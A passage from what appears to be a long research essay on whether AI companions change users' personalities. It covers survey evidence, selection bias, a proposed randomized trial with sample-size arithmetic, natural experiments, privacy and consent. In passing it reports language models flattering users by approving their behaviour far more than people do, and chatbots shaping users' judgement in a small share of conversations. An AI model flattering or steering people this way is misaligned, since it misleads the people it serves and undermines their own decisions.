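*Too much ChatGPT?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by Azeem and Abbas of 326 business students in Pakistan. They asked first about conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, then about AI use for coursework, and finally about grades and confidence. More conscientious students used AI less, while the other two traits made no significant difference. Students who used AI more felt less capable and more helpless, and had slightly lower grades. AI may have undermined their confidence, but Azeem and Abbas measured confidence only once, so the heavy users may have lacked it from the start.

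Results differ in other samples. Petrova (2026), in *Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models*, reports that among 784 people in China who had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, extraverts used it more often and conscientiousness had no direct link with use. Among the Chinese medical students in *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, only neuroticism was related to how often they used AI, and each extra point was associated with about 10% lower odds of more frequent use. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) also describes earlier findings on traits and AI use as inconsistent.

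Some of the inconsistency probably comes from treating all uses of AI as the same. Conscientious medical students did not use AI more overall, but they were more likely to use it to work through clinical cases. Neurotic people may avoid AI for coursework and still confide in it. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that among 103 users of Chinese companion apps, the more neurotic felt closer to the AI. A researcher might therefore find that devoted companion users are more neurotic than everyone else even if the companions had no effect on their personalities.

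Users and non-users can also differ in education. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, 31% of non-users had only a primary education or less, compared with 18% of companion users. Comparing users of one chatbot with users of another does not remove such differences. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that Replika users had more positive attitudes to AI than ChatGPT users and rated their own understanding of AI lower.

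### How selection can look like change

Suppose 500 people use an AI companion, 500 don't, and nobody's extraversion ever changes. Shy people are more likely to use the companion, so the users' true average is 2.9 on a five-point extraversion questionnaire and the non-users' is 3.3. A single survey would show that users are 0.4 points less extraverted, and someone could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the companion.

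A careful researcher would measure everyone twice, a year apart, and compare users and non-users who started with the same score. Take a user and a non-user who both scored 3.1 the first time. With a reliability of 0.85 in each group, the usual correction for regression to the mean gives their expected second scores:

user: 0.85 × 3.1 + 0.15 × 2.9 = 3.07

non-user: 0.85 × 3.1 + 0.15 × 3.3 = 3.13

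The user's first score was above the average for users, so it was probably a little too high, and the second score tends to be lower. The non-user's first score was probably a little too low. The researcher would find that users ended the year 0.06 points less extraverted than non-users who had started with the same score. With 500 people in each group, this difference would probably be statistically significant. It equals about 0.09 standard deviations, or more than four years of ordinary trait change, and it comes entirely from selection and measurement error.

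The researcher could avoid this mistake by comparing the average change in each group, which is zero for both. But that comparison fails if people take up a companion during an unusually bad month, because their scores would recover anyway. To choose between the two methods, the researcher needs to know why people started using a companion.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues contacted their Character.AI users again after about a year, and 439 of the 1,182 answered. All were US residents recruited through Prolific. In both surveys, participants rated their wellbeing on six statements about topics including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from other people. The researchers also measured three kinds of engagement with chatbots: how large a part chatbots played in daily life (intensity), whether people used them for companionship, and how freely they disclosed personal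 matters. In the second survey only, they asked how much time participants spent with other people in person.

Participants who were more engaged at the second survey tended to have lower wellbeing and spend less time with people. The table gives these associations in standard deviations, adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app. The wellbeing figures are also adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier.

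| Kind of engagement | First-survey engagement and later wellbeing | Second-survey engagement and wellbeing | Second-survey engagement and time with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.07 (just short of significant) | −0.15 |

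These associations are small. A difference of 0.08 standard deviations in wellbeing is about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The paper's main result is even smaller because it multiplies two associations. People who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second (0.42), and those who used them more intensively in the second survey tended to report lower wellbeing (−0.08), so the path from early use to later wellbeing is 0.42 × −0.08, or −0.03. The path from engagement through reduced human contact to wellbeing is about −0.02.

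Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company and that this lowers wellbeing. But the most important correlations are between answers from the same survey. As with heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, an event such as a break-up could explain both the chatbot use and the low wellbeing. The researchers also asked about time with other people only once, so they can't show that it fell for anyone.

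The researchers also tested whether the timing of use mattered by replacing engagement at the second survey with simulated values for times between the two surveys. The closer these times were to the first survey, the weaker the link with wellbeing. Chatbots might have a harmful effect that soon fades, but one would also expect this pattern if unhappy people turned to chatbots.

Selective dropout also makes the raw averages misleading, because the first survey's averages include people who did not return for the second. Happier people and the most intensive users were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, and the average across all six statements fell by nearly 0.3 standard deviations. Judging roughly from the published figures, those who returned had started out about 0.2 standard deviations less happy than the full group, which would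 explain most of the apparent fall. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout in their models, but no correction can fully make up for losing 63% of a sample.

The clearest result is that people who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for how much they already did so at the start. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described a companionship-like relationship rose from 173 to 217. Some people evidently become companion users without setting out to, so measuring their traits when they first download an app for company may already be too late for a baseline.

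### Whether loneliness or the chatbot came first

More frequent surveys can help show which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Participants answered up to four surveys, four months apart, and 979 completed them all (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions.

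People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and heavier chatbot use also predicted greater isolation later. The researchers asked about break-ups, house moves and other major events, so such events are less likely to explain the results than in the Character.AI study. But they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

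The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. But the broader measure was more stable, so it may have changed too slowly to show an effect within four months. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

A six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), found even less sign of a lasting social effect. It distinguished about seven uses of ChatGPT, from conversation and advice to translation and programming, and modelled both people's starting levels of use, loneliness and wellbeing and how these changed. People who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and their loneliness was in turn linked to lower wellbeing. This pattern appeared when comparing people at one time, but not when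 comparing how their use, loneliness and wellbeing changed over the six months.

The researchers suggest that any harm from social use may be short-lived. Selection is at least as good an explanation, since lonely people would start with lower scores and stay there. The only reported fall in wellbeing over time was among people who used ChatGPT for programming, and loneliness did not explain it. The study tested so many uses that this result could be chance. It might also reflect what was happening to programmers' jobs.

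### No repeated measurements of personality

None of these follow-up studies measured personality traits more than once. Azeem and Abbas surveyed their students three times but asked about personality only in the first survey. No published study appears to have measured the Big Five repeatedly in the same people while recording their use of AI.

Researchers already have some of the data such a study would need. PsyPost describes an analysis of three long-running panels, from Australia, the United States and the Netherlands, in which 63,502 people have answered questions about both their Big Five traits and their loneliness more than once. The panels began years before ChatGPT came out, so they could supply trait scores from before their members had used a chatbot. But without questions about AI companions, they can't show whether users' traits have changed differently from other people's.

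### What users say has changed

For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle friends, partners or relatives. Participants said that this had made them more empathetic and better at communicating. Some also began to doubt themselves or worried about losing what made them unique. If these accounts are accurate, AI advice might raise agreeableness in some people and lower emotional stability in others, and averaging across users would make both changes harder to detect.

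One participant was embarrassed to ask people for help because it felt like owing them a favour, but didn't feel this way with AI. This may help shy people get advice they would otherwise go without, though it also means they get less practice at asking people. Wan and Hwang suggest that successful users may come to need AI less as they learn the skills themselves. That would be good evidence of lasting change, since the new behaviour would have to continue without the chatbot, but a single interview can't establish that this happens.

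Several participants valued AI because they saw it as neutral, unlike friends, who always took their side. But Cheng and colleagues found that language models approved of users' behaviour far more often than people did. Participants may have asked different questions or used less flattering models. They may also have mistaken agreement for objectivity, as many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. People who can't tell whether an AI is flattering them are poor judges of whether it has made them more considerate.

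Two comments in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) suggest how a companion might affect confidence. One respondent considered AI better than a real person because its words "uplift me and motivate me to be better". Another trusted it because it was "completely aware of who I am". The second respondent seems to treat the AI as an authority on their character, which is what Osler worries about. Neither comment shows whether the person behaves differently.

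For *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had used a companion app for at least six months, then surveyed 612 users in mainland China. Users who felt more attached to their companion reported a clearer sense of who they were (standardised coefficient 0.51). They were also less lonely (−0.32) and happier (0.41), and these qualities in turn went with more social activity offline. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

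Zhang and colleagues mostly measured how much people used chatbots, while Liu and colleagues measured how attached they felt. Liu and colleagues also surveyed people only once. Those who disliked their companion or felt worse for using it had probably already quit, so the remaining users would look content. People who already had a firm sense of identity may also have found it easier to bond with a companion. Even if the companion did make people surer of who they were, a shy user could become surer that she is shy without becoming more or less shy.

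Interviewing people more than once would reduce the reliance on memory. The review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes a Norwegian study in which researchers interviewed 25 Replika users repeatedly. When updates or faults changed how their companion behaved, some users lost trust in it, grieved for the relationship and gave it up. Their grief shows that the relationship mattered to them, but a reaction to one loss does not show that their personalities changed.

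All these accounts help researchers decide what to measure. They describe changes that a Big Five questionnaire could miss, such as a fear of becoming less distinctive, and they suggest which situations to ask about. They can't be used to estimate how common a change is, because people who feel that AI has changed them are more likely to volunteer. They also record how people see themselves. Wan and Hwang's participants may well have become more empathetic, but the friends and partners they were asking about are best placed to judge that.

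### Signs of influence in conversation logs

Companies that run chatbots can look for influence in conversations without relying on what users remember. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment", which Anthropic defines as an AI shaping someone's beliefs, values or actions so heavily that it fundamentally compromises their own judgement. An example would be a chatbot telling a user to put self-protection above talking to her partner, when she cares more about talking.

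Severe potential for this was rare, appearing in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. An estimated one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk was higher in those conversations. Software development accounted for about 40% of use and carried little risk, while conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried substantially more.

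These rates are per conversation, and companion users have many conversations. If every conversation carried the one-in-1,300 risk, someone who had one a day would have about a one in four chance of at least one such conversation within a year. But the risk is probably much lower for most people and much higher for a few, because vulnerable users and personal subjects raise it. How far it is concentrated in the same people can't be determined from a week of separate conversations.

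Most of the figures also cover potential harm. The researchers found fewer conversations in which harm seemed to have happened, for instance because a user had acted on the chatbot's advice. The Decoder reports that the affected users initially rated their conversations positively, so satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem. But even a user who sends a message Claude wrote and later regrets it has made only one decision under its influence. To find out whether such decisions add up to a change in personality, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and learn how they behaved outside their chats.

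### Attachment, addiction or ordinary habit

Researchers disagree about how strong users' bonds with chatbots are. Impram, Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's relationships with chatbots and robots, and compared what each study had measured with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. They concluded that the studies did not demonstrate either (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

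In attachment theory, someone attached to a person wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as attachment. Addiction requires something like losing control over use, neglecting other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of student Replika users, 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt at least moderately supported by the chatbot. These answers describe companionship, but they don't measure whether the students could do without the chatbot.

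The review shows that the evidence was weak, and leaves open whether some users really are attached or addicted. It was small and covered research only up to 2025. The team's original search records had not survived, so they reconstructed the set of studies and do not present it as complete. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes newer research by Shen and colleagues, which found that addictive patterns of use affected some people's daily lives and suggested that chatbot design was partly to blame.

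Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. Someone who can't plan their week without AI and someone who can't fall asleep without saying goodnight to their AI might both score high on the same questionnaire.

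Whether a user's bond with an AI companion is called attachment or addiction probably matters less for personality than what the user does because of it. The TESSERA model requires neither for traits to change. An ordinary nightly habit could change Nora's traits if it changed how she acted with other people. Without that change in behavior, even an intense attachment could leave her traits as they were.

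## How unrequested personality change could be detected

Researchers have already tried most parts of a trial that could detect unrequested personality change, but not in the same study. Kirk and colleagues kept about 1,800 people talking to an AI for four weeks, Guingrich and Graziano gave their control group a different daily activity, and the PEACH team asked friends and relatives for ratings. A trial of trait change would need to combine these features and measure traits repeatedly over a much longer period.

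### A trial lasting a year

Suppose Nora, Omar and Priya volunteer for a study. All three are curious about AI companions but have never used one regularly. The study excludes current users because they might already have changed, and people with no interest in companions because they might react less than those who seek them out. A computer assigns each volunteer to a group at random. For twenty minutes every weekday over six months, Nora talks to an outgoing but rather disorganised AI companion, Omar talks to a reserved, organised one, and Priya writes a private diary about the same topics.

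The diary is an active control. Thinking about oneself every day may change a person's answers to a personality questionnaire, even if nobody replies. The word games in the Replika trial took up time but involved no such reflection. Priya may still use ChatGPT on her own, which would make the groups more alike. The researchers should therefore ask all participants about other AI use.

All three fill in the 60-item Big Five questionnaire twice before the trial starts, then after one, three and six months. They never do so straight after a conversation, when a good mood could raise their scores. The personality questions are mixed with others about sleep, work and news to make their purpose less obvious. The researchers also check measurement invariance, in case participants have started to interpret words differently, such as by counting evenings with a chatbot as "sociable".

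Each volunteer would name three people who see them regularly, and these informants would rate the volunteer on the same occasions. Unlike the PEACH team, the researchers would ask volunteers not to tell their informants what they are doing or which group they are in. Some volunteers will tell them anyway, so the researchers should ask the informants at the end to guess the volunteer's group.

Repeated sampling of daily behaviour comes closest to measuring the trait itself. For two weeks before the trial, and again near the end, Nora reports in a phone app five times a day what she has been doing, with whom, and how talkative or tense she has been. The main analysis leaves out moments with the AI, because a lively chat with a companion is weak evidence of how she treats her colleagues.

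These short reports could also make change in one person easier to detect. Suppose stable differences between people account for a quarter of the variation in momentary reports, which is within the range that Bauditz and colleagues cite. The reliability of an average of k reports is then

reliability = 0.25k / (0.25k + 0.75)

With 70 reports, the reliability is 0.96 and the smallest reliable change falls to about 0.56 standard deviations, roughly half that of Nora's questionnaire. These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the reports as independent, but one bad fortnight would affect all 70.

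After six months, all the volunteers stop using AI companions, and the researchers measure them again one, three and six months later. The researchers can then distinguish a lasting change from one that needs daily conversation to sustain it. They should interpret the first month's results cautiously because some users grieve when they lose a companion, and grief could look like a rise in neuroticism. If Nora's group is still more extraverted than Priya's after six months without the companion, and her friends and daily reports agree, a change in the trait is the most likely explanation.

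### How many people it would take

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials*, set out the standard formula for comparing two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, it gives

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples that number, so detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570.

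Measuring traits at the start reduces these numbers. Most of the variation in extraversion at the end of the trial exists because people already differed at the beginning. If first and last scores correlate at r, adjusting for the first score removes a share r² of the variation, and the formula becomes

people per group = 15.7 / d² × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, this leaves 36% of the original number, so 565 people per group are enough for an effect of 0.1.

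| True difference (d) | No baseline score | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 290 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 3,200 | 2,260 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |

Soto and John's eight-week retest suggests that a correlation of 0.8 is realistic over a couple of months, but it may be too high for a year-long trial. Across 20 health trials, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.50 between patients' first and later answers, and the correlation fell as the time between answers grew. Personality scores are steadier than reports of pain or fatigue, but a cautious researcher would plan for 0.7 and recruit 800 people per group. Testing all five traits also creates five chances of a false positive. Using a stricter 1% significance level for each trait would raise the sample needed at a correlation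 of 0.8 from 565 people per group to about 840.

Adjusting for first scores can mislead in a survey when the groups differ from the start, as in the example of 500 companion users and 500 non-users. Random assignment removes that problem because any starting difference is due to chance. The adjustment then also helps with regression to the mean. Clifton and Clifton (2019) point out in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that people's change scores are nearly always correlated with their first scores, usually negatively.

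Dropout increases the number of volunteers a trial needs. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 91% of the people who had at least one conversation reached the end. At that rate, getting 565 complete answers per group would take about 620 volunteers per group. If only 37% came back, as in the Character.AI study, it would take more than 1,500, and those who returned might be unusual. Other people stay in a study but stop using the AI. Among the 439 who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had given up chatbots. A trial has to keep measuring such people and count them in their original group, because leaving them out would mean comparing enthusiasts with everybody else instead of comparing randomly assigned groups.

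Such a trial would be expensive but possible. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, twenty minutes every weekday for six months would come to about 43 hours, or £520 per person. Three groups of 620 would cost nearly £1 million in pay for the daily sessions alone.

### Why a group can show a change that no member can

Suppose Nora's group ends the trial 0.1 standard deviations more extraverted than Priya's, which is 0.07 points on the five-point scale. Nora herself would need to gain about 0.75 points, more than ten times as much, to pass the reliable change index.

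The group comparison works because individual ups and downs largely cancel out. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8, individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. The average of 565 such changes has a standard deviation about 24 (√565) times smaller. The difference between two such averages would typically differ from its true value by about 0.026 points. A real difference of 0.07 points is more than two and a half times that, so the trial would probably detect it.

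Measurement error alone would make the index flag about 14 of the 565 people in Nora's group as having risen. If the AI raised everyone by 0.07 points, the count would rise to about 21. Nobody could tell which seven were extra, and it would matter little, because all 565 would have changed by the same amount.

The count still helps distinguish a small change in everyone from a large change in a few people. If one person in ten rose by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the group's average would also rise by 0.1 standard deviations, but the index would flag about 38 people. Researchers should publish the number of reliable changes in each group, in both directions, next to the averages.

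### Movement towards the AI's own profile

The personalities of Li and colleagues' participants may have moved towards GPT-4o's, or the participants may have described themselves more favourably. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by assigning Nora and Omar to AIs with different personality profiles, as long as each profile has one attractive trait that the other lacks.

Suppose talking to either AI makes people rate themselves 0.10 standard deviations higher on both extraversion and conscientiousness, because they feel good or want to look good. Suppose they also move 0.05 towards their own AI on each trait. The groups would then change like this:

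| Group's AI | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing and disorganised (Nora) | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Reserved and organised (Omar) | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Difference | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Flattering answers affect both rows equally, so subtracting one row from the other removes their effect. If people were only giving desirable answers, both differences would be zero. Steadier answers on the second occasion would also cancel out, since they should affect both groups equally. With a longer list of traits, researchers could use Li and colleagues' distance measure to test whether each group moved closer to its own AI's profile than to the other's.

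Giving people AIs with different personalities is feasible. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk to AI assistants instructed to take on particular traits and opinions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a framework used to measure and shape the personalities that 18 models displayed. But a personality set by written instructions can change when users ask it to. Kirk and colleagues found that when simulated users asked an AI to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. If an AI's personality moved closer to its user's over six months, the comparison between AIs with different personalities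 would be unreliable.

It is also unclear what counts as an AI's profile. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue that language models' answers to personality tests don't measure anything equivalent to human personality. The trial can avoid that dispute because it only requires each AI to have a consistent manner that users notice. But Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that a chatbot's answers about itself may not match what people perceive when they talk to it. Outside readers should therefore rate samples of the conversations without knowing which AI produced them, and their ratings should define the two profiles.

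Differences in how much people like the two AIs could still affect the results. Li and colleagues suggest that people may engage more with an AI whose traits they find attractive, which would strengthen its influence. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, introverted participants rated introverted models as less trustworthy and competent, so Omar's reserved companion may not appeal even to reserved people. The trial should require the same minimum time with each AI and record any extra time. People might also become less like their AI. If Nora's talkative companion does most of the talking, she may become quieter, and the differences in the table would have the opposite signs.

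### Reading personality from chats

Questionnaires take effort, but chatbot users already produce a great deal of text. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), a study at ETH Zurich, tested how much that text reveals about personality. The researchers collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three classes on each Big Five trait. The classifier beat chance in several cases but not all.

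Desmarais reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the classifier's accuracy reached 61% at best. It did well on agreeableness and emotional stability, poorly on conscientiousness, and better with a longer chat history. Chats about relationships and personal reflection were especially useful for predicting extraversion, with accuracy 44% above the baseline. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline were one in three, the classifier would be right for about 48% of users.

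Sorting users into thirds is far too coarse to detect a small change. If everyone became 0.1 standard deviations more extraverted, even a perfect three-way classifier would change its label for only about 7% of people. A classifier that mislabels at least four users in ten would make far more errors than that.

Other attempts have had similar limits. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), ChatGPT's estimates correlated at .44 on average with people's own ratings when the conversation was meant to reveal their personality, but at only about .13 when the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports that three newer models also did poorly when tested on 555 interviews about people's recent experiences. *Understanding ourselves through AI* (Lubag, 2024)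 describes a study in which 1,444 students talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. The resulting scores were reliable but did not separate the traits well, so a change in one trait could easily show up as a change in another.

Chatting with an AI can change how people write without changing what they are like, and this is the main problem, which better classifiers would not solve. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users' wording moved towards the model's about as much as it does towards a human partner's. If Nora's companion is warm and exuberant, her messages to it may become warmer too. A classifier would then rate her as more agreeable than before, even if she still wrote to her sister in the same way. The effect is not universal. *Mind the Style* (2026) found no broad adoption of a chatbot's style in short conversations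 about a task, but it leaves long personal conversations with a companion to future work.

Users may also let the AI write for them. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that after a language model polishes or rewrites a text, the text is less predictive of its author's traits and gives readers a different impression of the author's personality. If Priya pastes an AI-written email into a chat and asks for a shorter version, a personality classifier may score the AI's writing instead of hers.

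Users' topics also change over time, which can look like a change in personality. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 825,000 interactions from 300 people and found that they used ChatGPT for more and more purposes, including mental health, and disclosed more about themselves. Someone who switches from asking about spreadsheets to discussing a breakup will sound more neurotic, even if their personality is the same. Classifiers can also become less accurate for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tried to identify scientists' native languages from their papers. Performance fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the years, but most of the fall came before large language models, around the time that machine translation improved.

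Text would be better evidence if people produced it away from the AI. In the trial, Nora could describe her week aloud to a researcher on each occasion, with no chatbot there to imitate or to write for her. Chat logs are better for recording what she and the AI talked about, and for how long, than for measuring her personality.

Researchers can get such logs without a company's help. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their right under European data protection law to obtain their records and then donated them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) drew on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria who exported their complete ChatGPT histories. Members of the long-running panels in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands could also export and donate theirs. Their trait scores go back to before ChatGPT's release, and their histories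 would show when they began to use it and what for. This would be the best observational study now possible, although heavy users would still differ from light ones in other ways.

### Releases, outages and withdrawn models

Companies and regulators sometimes change who can use an AI for reasons unrelated to the users' personalities. Such natural experiments can avoid some of the selection that affects surveys. Suppose a company launches a companion in one country a year before another, and panels in both countries measure traits before and after:

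effect = change in the early country − change in the late country

This removes any lasting difference between the countries and any trend they share. It assumes that people's traits in these countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, which might not hold if one of the countries had a recession.

Dilution is a greater problem. In the Pew survey, 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship. If a companion changed each user by 0.1 standard deviations and 4% of people used it, the national average would move by 0.004 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting that shift would take nearly a million people per country, or about 350,000 with good baseline scores. Studying only the people who used the companion would require far fewer participants but would reintroduce selection bias.

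Outages affect all users at once, whatever their personality, so researchers could use them to see whether Nora phones a friend when her AI companion is unavailable. That would help test whether companions displace contact with other people. But outages usually last only hours, which is too short to reveal much about her traits.

Withdrawing a model can create a longer natural experiment. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers within days, after users objected. If GPT-4o had remained unavailable, researchers could have compared people who had talked to it every night with people who had used it for work, as long as someone had measured both groups beforehand. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of distress after outages and changes to AI companions, so a survey in the first weeks would largely measure that distress.

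Replika's 2023 change created a sharper dividing line. That February, its maker removed erotic role play from the app, and in March it restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February. People who joined in late January could therefore have the old Replika back, while those who joined a few days later could not. Neither group knew the rule in advance, so comparing them would be close to random assignment, if the publicity did not change who signed up. But people who had just joined were unlikely to be very attached yet, and the comparison would leave out those who had been with their companion for years, who probably felt the change most. It would also need trait scores from both groups.

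### What only companies can do

A company with tens of millions of users can detect effects too small for any university to detect. It can withhold a new feature, such as a warmer manner or a longer memory, from a random group for a year and compare that group with everyone else. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, about as much as a group's average moves in an ordinary year, would take roughly 14,000 people per group. If one in twenty users answered both questionnaires, the company would have to invite about 280,000 people per group, which it could do in an afternoon.

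The answers might still be misleading, because people who like the warmer version may be more willing to fill in a survey about themselves, and unhappy users may have left. The company would need to follow up with a sample of people who did not reply, including those who had cancelled. People in the group without the feature could also use it in a rival's chatbot, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

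The company also knows which model each person used, for how long and on what subjects, so it doesn't have to rely on users' memories. It could check whether people who chatted more also changed more, though that comparison would no longer be randomized. It can't see how people behave outside the app, such as whether Nora speaks up in meetings. To find that out, it would need her permission and her friends' cooperation.

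A company also has an interest in finding no personality change, so outside researchers should register the analysis in advance and have the right to publish it. The MIT and OpenAI trial shows that companies and outside researchers can work together, and adding a Big Five questionnaire at the start and end of a similar trial would cost very little.

### The privacy cost

A company that tracked personality change by analysing chats would have to score every user's personality repeatedly, and those scores would then be available for other purposes. Cögendez and colleagues studied inference from chats as a privacy risk, because someone who knows a person's traits can tailor messages to influence them. Li and colleagues see a benign use in companions that infer a user's traits and display matching positive ones, but this would also use personality measurements to shape the user.

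A classifier's low accuracy does little to protect users. One that is right about half the time is too inaccurate to show whether Nora has changed, but it could still help a political campaign choose which of two messages to send to each of ten million people, because errors cancel out across a large group, as they do in a trial. Desmarais reports that the ETH Zurich team considered the risk to any one person quite small but saw "major risks at large scale". Removing names from chats would not prevent this, because people's traits show in how they write and what they write about.

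People also tell chatbots a great deal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users' comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100, far above the other signs of attachment, and was slightly higher with warmer models. Users who confide in a companion probably don't expect the company to use what they say to assess their personality.

Voluntary questionnaires are more accurate and less intrusive than covert scoring, so the case for scoring everyone's chats is weak. A company can ask a random sample, keep the answers apart from advertising and product data, publish only group averages and delete individual scores after the last follow-up. To keep people's behaviour natural, Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their study to ask for permission to collect conversations, so participants could decide knowing what they had written.

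### Assigning people to a possible harm

Researchers who suspect that AI companions change personalities need a good reason to assign people to use one. The best reason is that millions of people already use companions, and nobody measures what happens to their traits. A trial with two AI groups of 620 would expose about 1,240 more people, with their consent and under supervision. Researchers also don't know whether the average effect is good, bad or absent, and a fair trial usually requires that uncertainty.

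Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm AI produces signs of dependency in one extra person out of every 23, which would mean about 27 extra cases in a group of 620. Stopping can also make people feel worse, even when the AI isn't affectionate. Among participants who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and offered them educational material every week and at the end. Participants used the button only for technical faults. A trial of trait change should keep these safeguards, but a debriefing can't undo a change that is lasting by definition. The index also can't detect small changes in individuals, so a safety committee would have to watch for distress, compulsive use and withdrawal from friends, and stop the trial if these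 became more common in one group.

Li and colleagues warn that someone could design an AI to seem submissive, anxious or self-denying and so draw users towards those traits. Researchers should not assign anyone to such an AI for six months. Comparing an outgoing AI with a reserved one would be much safer, because neither trait is a defect, but researchers would learn little about how far a harmful AI could push people. Excluding people with serious mental health problems is equally sensible, but it leaves out some of the users who may be most at risk.

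Researchers could instead recruit people who already use a companion and randomly assign half of them to take a three-month break. The only new risk to participants is the distress of stopping, and the trial would include the heavy users whom paid volunteers represent badly. However, it would test whether change reverses. If two years with a companion had lastingly altered Omar's agreeableness, three months without it might make no difference, and the trial would miss the change.

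## Consent to personality change, in ethics and law

Anyone who joined a year-long trial of AI companions would first have to sign a consent form mentioning that their personality might change, whereas someone who downloads a companion app only has to accept its terms of service.

### What users agree to

When Omar joins PEACH, he chooses to increase his conscientiousness and agrees to ten weeks of coaching. Nora downloads an AI companion because she wants someone to talk to in the evening. Nobody has told her which trait might change or in which direction, and the conversations have no end date.

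By carrying on, Nora can fairly be said to consent to consequences she can see, such as the hour of sleep she loses. That argument is less convincing for a change she can't see, and most people who discussed personal topics with GPT-4o for nine minutes noticed no change in how they saw themselves, although their self-ratings had moved.

Therapy patients also agree to treatment for a problem without asking for a change in their traits. But doctors are expected to describe known side effects before treatment starts. A company offering an AI companion could do the same, though for now it could honestly tell users little more than that long use may change how they see themselves, and that nobody knows whether it changes their personality. Nora could accept that uncertainty, as volunteers in a trial do, but she would have very little to base a decision on.

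### Intended, foreseeable and unnoticed change

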